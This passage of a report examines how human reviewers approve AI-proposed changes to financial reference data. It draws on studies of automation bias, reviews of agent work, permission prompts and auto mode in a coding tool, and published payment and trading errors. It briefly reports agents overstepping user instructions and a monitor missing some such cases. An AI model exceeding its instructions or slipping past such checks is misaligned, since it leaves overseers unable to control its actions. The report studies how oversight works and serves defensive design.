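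Both groups got the same advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with errors was probably about twice the gap in the averages. But the comparison group got useful advice on those cases, so some of the gap may come from the other group lacking that help rather than being misled. The training evidently did not remove the problem, though the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

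Automation bias is much older than language models. Panko describes a 2005 study in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students who did not, because they often accepted its incorrect suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

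### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent may visit several websites and make many small decisions before it gives an answer, so the reviewer has more to check than a single value. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots.

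In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three then reached the right answer. Another participant relied on the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two of them.

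Participants found the full record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary by hand for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were right.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
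|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. Each design had its own tasks and only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers, so some of the differences between designs may reflect easier tasks or chance. The participants' explanations are more informative. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and some because the answer came with evidence. A sensible procedure can still contain one wrong step, such as reading the price for the wrong age group.

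The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the agent's full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. The answers came from GPT-5, a newer model than the one in the second study, and half of those in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
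|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. An institution that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that a new approval screen helped reviewers catch more errors when it only reduced wrongful rejections.

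With so few participants, the improvement in speed is uncertain, and a modest change in the catch rate could have gone unnoticed. Still, the increase in confidence after a missed error is a reason for caution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks next to completed requirements may have contributed. The display also ticked requirements that the agent's record incorrectly showed as met. A security master that shows a tick next to "announcement date supported by source" could have the same effect, particularly if the tick only means that the date appears somewhere in the notice.

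### Adding a second approver

Two analysts who each catch 70% of wrong proposals will together catch 91% only if the second is as good at catching the errors the first missed as at catching any others. In that case, the second analyst misses 30% of the 30% that the first missed, so 9% get through (0.3 × 0.3).

Suppose half of the errors are easy and each analyst catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%. Each analyst then catches 70% overall. Together they catch about 85%, because most of the errors the first analyst misses are hard for the second one too. If the second analyst repeats the first one's decisions, the pair catches 70%.

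Experiments with groups of three show a similar shortfall.

| Experiment | One person | Three people, if misses were independent | Three people, actual or pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, students checking a spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students checking a workbook | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono (1997), cited in Panko's review, checking software | 23% | 54% | 44% |

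Bishop and McDaid combined the results of every possible set of three students. The students never met in groups, so discussion cannot explain why the result fell short of 93%. Some errors were hard for most people to find. The extra people still helped considerably, and Panko found that they helped most with the hardest types of error.

The benefit of group review came from members searching separately. When Panko's students met after working alone, no group found any new errors, and one group dropped an error that a member had caught. Two analysts could therefore get most of the benefit by recording their findings separately and having software combine them.

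Hospitals have tested second checks more directly, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. In an Australian trial, Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared wards when one nurse gave medicines and when two did. They found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of about 29%. This is well below the 70% reduction in remaining errors assumed in the simple calculation for two analysts, though the researchers counted errors in giving drugs and did not plant known errors for nurses to catch.

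Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. All of the pairs told to double-check noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those told to use a single check. A wrong dose based on the patient's weight was noticed by 33% of the double-checking pairs and 9% of the single-checking pairs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

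A check is independent only if the second person reaches an answer before seeing the first person's. This seems to be rare on hospital wards. When Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children, only about 1% of the required double checks were independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse had given the second information that the second should have worked out alone.

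In maker-checker software, the second approver usually sees the AI system's value, its explanation and a colleague's approval, all of which support the same answer. Adding approvers to this sequence can give a false sense of security. Banks have made large mistaken payments that three people approved. A better design for important fields would hide the first analyst's decision until the second analyst had read the source and entered a value.

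Whether a second approver is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the first one misses. Suppose 0.5% of proposed supplier bank accounts are wrong, the first analyst catches 70% of them and the second catches half of the rest. With the loss of $50,000 used earlier, the second review prevents an expected loss of $37.50 and costs $25. For delisting dates, with 2% wrong, a loss of $1,000 and the same catch rates, the second review prevents an expected loss of only $3 and costs $5.

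### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking analysts to enter a value before they see the AI system's value has the best support. It is close to double entry, which did far better than visual checking in all three data-entry experiments. It also makes agreeing with the system as much work as disagreeing, removing the imbalance that Beck and colleagues found harmful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a related idea with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked these designs least, so analysts may look for ways around them.

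The main drawback is that the analyst has to do much of the work that the AI system was meant to save. If having the analyst enter a delisting date first raised the catch rate from 50% to 90%, it would prevent a further $8 of losses per proposal at the 2% error rate. For a postcode with the same error rate and a loss of $20 per error, the same increase would prevent 16 cents per proposal. An institution could therefore reserve this method for fields where errors are expensive.

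Evidence for showing the source passage is weaker. A passage saves the analyst from searching a long notice, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued highlighted evidence. But they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when they had the cited text. The agent's record determines which evidence the reviewer sees, so a passage can make a wrong answer convincing. Showing every date in a delisting notice, with the event it refers to, would give the analyst a reason to choose between them, but none of these experiments tested that design.

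Planting known errors could improve reviewers' catch rate as well as measure it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into later periods with rare targets and no feedback. A data team could start a shift with 20 practice proposals, half of them wrong, and show the analyst the correct answers.

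Planting errors may also increase wrongful rejections. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rare targets make people less willing to report a target but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Practice therefore makes people more willing to report a target, even when none is there. Because correct proposals greatly outnumber wrong ones, an institution should measure both missed errors and wrongful rejections before and after it introduces planted errors. The planted errors also need to resemble those the AI system makes, because an analyst used to finding impossible dates may still miss wrong dates that look plausible.

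Evidence from software inspection gives some support for smaller queues. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a common method that limits each session to about 100 program statements, because longer inspections find a smaller share of errors. Teams using this method usually find 60% to 80% of errors. The limit can't be converted directly into a number of data changes, since one complicated offer may take longer to check than 50 postcodes. However, the breast-screening trial found no benefit from reversing the order of cases in a batch.

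In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points. They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and do not test them. A shorter queue would not resolve their concern about skills, because an analyst who only approves drafts may still gradually lose the ability to interpret a difficult notice. Having analysts prepare some records without AI might help.

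How an institution shortens each analyst's queue probably matters as much as the queue's length. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are wrong. If the institution splits them among more analysts, each analyst has fewer to review, but still only about 1% of them are wrong. If software instead accepts 8,000 low-risk proposals, ten of them wrong, the remaining 2,000 contain 90 errors, or 4.5%. The experiments on rare targets suggest that analysts would catch a larger share of the errors when errors are more common. But the ten errors the software accepted would get through, so fewer errors remain overall only if the analysts' catch rate rises enough. If analysts caught 60% of the errors in the full queue, 40 would remain. With the shorter queue, they would have to catch at least two-thirds of the 90 errors to do as well.

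## How approval works in daily use

Records of daily use show how people review AI proposals when nobody has planted errors for them to find, but the records seldom show which proposals were wrong. The most detailed recent records come from programmers who use AI agents. Banks and hospitals have much longer experience with staff who review automated alerts.

### Permission requests in a coding tool

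Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. In its original default setting, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic does not explain the rise, which could come from better models, different users or less careful checking.

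Both figures cover only the requests that users still receive. By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. In auto mode, a language model checks the riskier actions against what the user asked for and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. The model does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. In early tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

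Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic compared it with human approval. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

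The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some evidence that people do decline in the way Turan's simulation assumed. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. An analyst whose main job is to check data would probably catch more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

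Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contains an error. Still, people seem to pay more attention to one decision about the whole approach than to dozens about single steps. A data team could apply this by having an analyst closely examine the rule for handling a type of corporate action, instead of clicking through every value the rule produces.

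### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Part of the difference may be because people who distrust the tool stop using it before their 750th session.

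Watching an agent work is less suitable for a security master than for programming. A programmer can stop the agent and undo its edits, but a valuation or payment system may use a wrong value from the security master before anyone intervenes.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Most reviews that did not end in approval were comments without a verdict, so these figures are not comparable with the 97% for permission requests. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

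Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments per review on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. The drop in comments doesn't settle the question either, because even careful reviewers comment less when they find fewer faults.

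### How many systems ask for approval

AI agents commonly ask for approval during a task. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 do so. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour.

The survey relied on public documentation, so it shows which features exist but not how much people use them. Claude Code, for example, offers run-time approval, but many users switch it off. The survey also found no system that uses a language model to judge whether an action matches the user's intent. Anthropic's auto mode does much the same, but it came out only weeks before the survey's April cut-off.

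When AI agents do a lot of work, people may see very little of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Other AI agents often examine the flagged cases first. The quality of this review therefore depends mainly on how well software picks the 50, which readers can't judge from the number of human reviews.

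### What a rejection rate can show

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 98% of proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

The rejection rate is more useful if the institution also knows how many proposals were wrong. Reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of proposals they rejected or corrected. Counting corrections as rejections, this gives an upper limit:

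catch rate ≤ rejection rate ÷ error rate

Suppose analysts review 10,000 proposals, of which 200 (2%) are wrong, and reject 150 (1.5%). Even if every rejected proposal is wrong, they catch only 75% of the errors and let 50 wrong values into the approved record. With the same 150 rejections, the maximum share of errors caught depends heavily on the error rate.

| Error rate | Wrong proposals in 10,000 | Highest possible catch rate |
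|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 75% |
| 5% | 500 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 15% |

If analysts reject more proposals than are wrong, as in the first row, the formula sets no useful limit. The same may be true of Claude Code. If 1% of its permission requests are dangerous, users who reject 3% could be stopping all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

To turn the limit into an estimate, the institution has to recheck both rejected and approved proposals. Suppose a second analyst finds that 100 of the 150 rejected proposals were wrong, then checks a random 500 of the 9,850 approved ones and finds five errors. That 1% error rate implies about 99 errors among all the approved proposals. The reviewers caught 100 of about 199 errors, or about 50%.

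Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 76%. If the analyst checked 2,000 approved proposals and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to 40% to 62%.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag payments that might involve money laundering, and analysts decide which alerts to pursue. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false alarms. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites an example from the US Government Accountability Office in which a large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a report to the authorities.

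The bank's analysts therefore dismissed more than 99% of alerts without an investigation, but this figure does not measure how many dismissals were right. Banks seldom learn whether a dismissal was right, because laundering that nobody investigates tends to stay hidden.

The share of alerts worth pursuing also varies with the software. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that a new model for finding money mules (people whose accounts pass on criminal money) raised the share of useful alerts from 61% to over 89% in live use at one institution. An analyst who dismissed 95% of alerts might be doing well with one system and badly with another.

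A criminal case against U.S. Bancorp gives better evidence about the transactions that analysts never saw (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, 2018). From 2009 to 2014, the company's bank limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. It tested the limits by investigating some transactions that fell outside them. The bank regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of those it tested, and in some cases as many as 80%.

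The bank then stopped testing. When it later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. U.S. Bancorp agreed to a $528 million penalty.

The tests covered items no analyst had seen, so they did not measure how well analysts judged the alerts they received. The equivalent in a security master is rechecking automatic updates, which no analyst has seen either. Bartolucci and Vivo's model can justify reviewing less when staff are busy, but only if the institution has a realistic estimate of the errors it lets through. U.S. Bancorp's bank had evidence for such an estimate but stopped collecting it.

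### Drug-safety alerts

Medical researchers have judged whether doctors were right to override individual software warnings. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, duplicate drugs and doses that are unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 of these alerts. Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate.

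The results for two kinds of alert show why an override rate alone says little.

| Alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney-function ones. An institution could likewise reject proposed changes to postcodes and delisting dates at the same rate while reviewing one carefully and the other poorly. It therefore needs to recheck decisions separately for each important field.

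In an intensive-care study, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

### What financial institutions report

Banks and custodians have published more about their plans for AI in data work than about the results of human review. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the custodian bank BNY had dozens of "digital employees", AI systems with their own logins and human managers. Some of these systems validated payment instructions. In February 2026, CNBC reported that Goldman Sachs was developing agents with Anthropic for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. The projects that Mintori and Malakian described in November 2026 were also unfinished. Assigning a human manager to an AI system makes clear who is responsible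 for it, but does not show how many of its errors the manager catches.

The measured results from Chainlink's pilots, the OCBC study and GLEIF's challenge procedure do not include the number of wrong proposals that reviewers caught. No bank, custodian or data vendor appears to have published that figure for AI-proposed changes to reference data.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Most research on human oversight of AI is theoretical or relies on controlled tests with artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh instead observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

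In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the tolerance and passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

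The same thing could happen with a share price. Suppose an AI system takes Tarn Valley's Frankfurt price, converts it to pounds and proposes it as the London closing price. On most days the two prices are close, so the proposal passes a 5% tolerance check and an analyst who looks only at the number approves it. When Frankfurt is closed for a holiday but London is trading, the system proposes an outdated price. An analyst who had checked the source of the earlier prices would have found the fault before the holiday.

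The laboratory's lead researcher also described errors that shift every label by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The resulting chart still looks plausible. A time-zone conversion can similarly move a record date by one day.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher relied on quick checks that could expose a faulty analysis. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate, so a chart in which they move together indicates an error. A reviewer could check a price just as quickly by confirming that the source names the right exchange and currency.

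Passi and Singh argue that reviewers can step in effectively only if they understand the system's limits, can see what it did and can control what it does next. They advise organisations to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and to secure access to a vendor's logs before anything goes wrong. Their fieldwork shows how errors escape review but not how often. The scientists they watched were also testing agents rather than working through a daily queue.

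### What an institution should log

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait for approval, how many approvals each reviewer makes per hour, how long each approval takes, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they catch. For reference data, the log should also record later reversals and independent rechecks.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
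|---|---|---|
| Rejections and corrections, by field and reason | An upper limit on the catch rate, if the error rate is known | Includes wrongful rejections |
| Time from opening a proposal to deciding | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the source | An open screen does not prove reading |
| Queue age and approvals per hour | Overload | Easy and hard cases differ |
| Later reversals | Errors that reached the approved record | Misses errors that nobody discovers |
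| Planted errors caught | The catch rate for those errors | Real errors may be harder to see |
| Rechecked random samples | Error rates after approval and after automatic acceptance | The second analyst can also miss errors |

A rise in corrections can mean that reviewers are checking more carefully, that the AI system has become worse, or that reviewers are changing correct values. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. To make this possible, the log should keep the AI system's original value, the analyst's final value and the source as it stood at the time.

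The log should record waiting time and reading time separately. In the study of code reviewers, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues grew longer. Reading time is more informative because it can show whether analysts had time to read what they approved. An analyst who approves 400 delisting notices in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, too little to read most of them.

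Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves a long run of proposals. A long run by itself is weak evidence of careless reviewing, because if 0.5% of proposals are wrong, there is a 61% chance that 100 in a row are all correct. It is still reasonable to recheck a few of the approvals, particularly if the reviewer made them quickly.

Reversals also need a recorded reason. If the London exchange postpones Tarn Valley's delisting, the delisting date in the security master has to change, even though it was correct when the analyst approved it. Counting that reversal as a review error would make the analyst look careless.

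Independent rechecks by a second analyst should cover approved, rejected and automatically accepted changes, and the analyst should have more time than the daily queue allows. Comparing the two analysts' results then helps to show how many errors get through under normal working conditions.

The institution should be careful when it compares the error rates of approved and automatic changes, because the routing rule sends the most doubtful proposals to people. Suppose 1% of approved changes turn out to be wrong, compared with 0.3% of automatic ones. Review may still have helped. If 3% of the proposals sent to people were wrong before review, the analysts removed about two-thirds of the errors.

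## Errors that people approved

Logs of daily use rarely show what reviewers were looking at when they approved an error. Court opinions and regulators' notices sometimes do, because investigators reconstruct costly mistakes screen by screen. The best-documented cases are errors in payments, orders and entitlements (what the holder of a security is owed). People and conventional software made these errors without AI, so the cases are evidence about approval but not about the quality of AI proposals.

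### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, most of which was not due for another three years. As part of a restructuring, the bank meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The bank's loan software, Flexcube, required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to redirect the principal to an internal account to keep it inside the bank.

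Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion in the resulting lawsuit describes the approvals. Redirecting the principal required changing three fields, labelled principal, front and fund. A contractor's employee changed only the first. A colleague checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that changing the principal field was enough.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning did not give the amount, and it would have been equally accurate for a correct payment, since the interest was supposed to leave. The approvers saw no figure that contradicted their belief. Displaying the total outgoing amount, roughly $900 million instead of the intended $7.8 million, would have done so.

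Citibank wired about $894 million of its own money in principal payments, according to the legal research site Midpage. It discovered the error the next day, asked for the money back and recovered about $385 million. Other lenders refused, and the trial court let them keep the money, ruling that it settled a debt Revlon owed. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment.

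Three approvals gave little protection here because the approvers all misunderstood the software in the same way. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

### Citigroup's basket trade

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order system accepted either a value or a number of share-index units. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units, when the right number was about 7,500. The system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

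The trader did check the size, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's closing price from the previous day. But the feed that supplied this price was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

This failure is closer to reference data than the others in this case. A stored closing price was missing, and the software turned the gap into a figure that appeared to confirm the order. A security master could make the same error if a missing share-merger ratio defaulted to 1. An analyst who checked the effect on each fund would then see no change and might conclude that the record was right. Showing an error message when a value is missing would be safer than using any default.

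A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. One warning should have compared the basket's total value with a limit of $100 million, but it could not show the total because of the missing market data. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final confirmation screen showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

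The system also had hard limits that the trader could not override. They blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed $248 billion from the basket. The other 291 orders passed because each was within the limits and no hard limit applied to their total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the whole basket since 2013. A fund similarly needs a limit on its combined price errors, because errors that are each small enough to pass can add up to a large one.

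Later controls blocked or suspended orders worth another $170 billion. One control paused trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had widened the limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since. A 5% limit would have paused more of the orders.

The trader found the error 11 minutes after placing the order, in a separate system that measured the desk's risk. The system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million. The monitoring desk had received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and had not escalated them.

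The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Within two weeks of the trade, the firm had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price tolerance to 5%.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. The employee who handled the payment and a second employee assigned to check it before processing the next morning both missed the error, according to Fortune (2025). The Financial Times reported that the amount field on a rarely used backup screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete.

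A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. Lake (2025) quotes Citigroup as saying there was "no impact to the bank or our client". The bank also said other controls would have stopped the money from leaving.

Published accounts do not describe the second employee's screen, so it is unclear whether that person misread the amount or never looked at it. Either way, a simple upper limit on the field would have rejected the amount, which was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets.

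### Samsung Securities' dividend and Bithumb's prizes

Samsung Securities, a Korean brokerage, owed its employees a dividend of 1,000 won for each company share they held through a staff ownership plan. In April 2018 an employee entered 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won. The firm credited staff with about 2.8 billion shares, although The Investor reported that only 89.3 million existed.

The correct dividend totaled about 2.8 billion won, so a reviewer who checked only the figure against the expected total would have found a match, much as the London trader did. Reports of the court rulings do not mention anyone who approved the entry. A Seoul court found that the firm had no internal monitoring of its employee dividend system, according to The Korea Times' *Court rules Samsung Securities must cover half of investors' damages* (2021).

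Samsung Securities took 37 minutes after recognising the error to halt trading in the shares, and almost an hour to withdraw them from accounts, according to *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) by the FSC, Korea's financial regulator. By then 16 employees had sold about five million shares, and the price had fallen by up to 12%. The employees never received the proceeds, because share sales take days to settle. But investors who had sold at the low price lost money, and Korea's Supreme Court has ordered the firm to pay 1.86 billion won to the National Pension Service, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

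The regulator ordered brokerages to separate the systems for cash and share dividends, so that entering the wrong unit could no longer turn one kind of dividend into the other. It also required caps on manual entries, such as 5% of a company's shares, and a daily check that investors' individual holdings add up to the total.

Almost the same error happened at Bithumb, a Korean cryptocurrency exchange, on 6 February 2026. Staff running a promotion entered "BTC" instead of "won" for 249 prize winners, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. The exchange credited them with 620,000 bitcoins, about 15 times as many as it held.

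Bithumb normally required several people to approve a payment, but its chief executive told the National Assembly that a system upgrade had left this step out, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). The exchange also had no separate account to cap what a promotion could pay out. It compared its records with its actual holdings once a day, while its competitor Upbit did so every five minutes.

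An approval checkpoint can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. After each software change, an institution could test its checkpoints by submitting a harmless proposal that should be held for approval and confirming that it is held.

Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins the same day. Winners had already sold the other 1,788, which the exchange replaced from its own assets. It also paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to Lee (2026) in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

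### A share merger at Robinhood

The loss most relevant to a security master began with a corporate action. In December 2022 Cosmos Health, a company listed on Nasdaq, merged every 25 of its shares into one and changed its name in the same week. Robinhood, an American broker, made a processing error that let customers sell shares they no longer had. It had to buy shares back at rising prices and lost $57 million (Fortune, 2023), about a third of its net loss for the quarter.

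Suppose a customer held 2,500 shares before the merger. The account should have shown 100 after it. If it still showed 2,500 and the customer sold all of them, the broker would have had to find 2,400 shares that the customer did not own.

FX News Group's *Robinhood confirms regulatory investigations into Q4 2022 processing error* quotes a disclosure in which Robinhood blamed late notification by third parties and failures in its own systems and operations. Neither account mentions anyone approving a wrong ratio. The loss seems to have come at least partly from a correct change that took effect too late, and a longer approval queue would have delayed it further. A broker could instead block sales of a security from the moment a share merger is due until customers' holdings reflect it. The block requires only the effective date, which companies usually announce in advance.

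### Evidence, limits and reversal

The cases differ in what the approver could have checked, whether software would have refused the entry, and how much the institution could undo.

| Case | Evidence against the error at approval | Hard limit | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | None on screen that contradicted the approvers' belief | None stopped it | $385 million returned early; the rest took a two-year lawsuit |
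| Basket trade | Correct totals in other fields and on the last screen | On each order, not on the basket | Most orders cancelled, but $1.4 billion of shares sold |
| $81 trillion credit | The amount itself | None stopped the entry | Within hours |
| Samsung Securities | The unit, shares instead of won | None on shares credited | Shares withdrawn in about an hour, after some sales |
| Bithumb | The unit, but the approval step was missing | None on the promotion's payouts | 99.7% the same day |
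| Robinhood | No approver reported | None reported | Bought shares back at a loss |

Hard limits would have been the simplest way to catch the most absurd values. A company cannot pay out 31 times as many shares as exist, and software can check for that without interpreting the terms of the dividend. The Revlon payment was harder to catch this way because it matched the outstanding loan. A limit would have helped only if it compared the payment with the interest due that day.

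Errors by language models tend to be plausible, more like the Revlon payment than the $81 trillion credit. A limit on dates won't stop a wrong date that is plausible, such as 17 April for Tarn Valley's announcement, so the approver needs the exchange's notice to check it against. Hard limits are still worth having because they take little effort to set up and don't depend on anyone's attention.

In two of the three Citigroup cases, someone found the error by looking at its effects on the desk's exposure or the bank's account balances. An institution could show such effects to approvers before they decide. An analyst who overlooked the reversed merger ratio in the earlier example would be much less likely to approve the change if the screen showed a £20,000 holding becoming £2 million. The preview has to use real prices, or it will mislead people as the −1 did. It also does little to help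 approvers catch a wrong announcement date, which may leave every holding unchanged.

Errors were easiest to reverse while they remained entries in one institution's own books. Once outsiders had received money or bought shares, recovery depended on lawsuits, settlement times or market prices. The Investor reports that Hanmaek, another Korean brokerage, went bankrupt after an input error in its automated options trading cost it 46.2 billion won in 2013. Holding the first payment to a new bank account, as suggested earlier, allows more time to correct a wrong account number before the money leaves.

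### Why published cases cannot give a failure rate

Errors that reviewers catch usually don't lead to a court opinion, fine or news report. Almost all published cases therefore involve errors that got past approval, and this would be true even if reviewers caught most errors.

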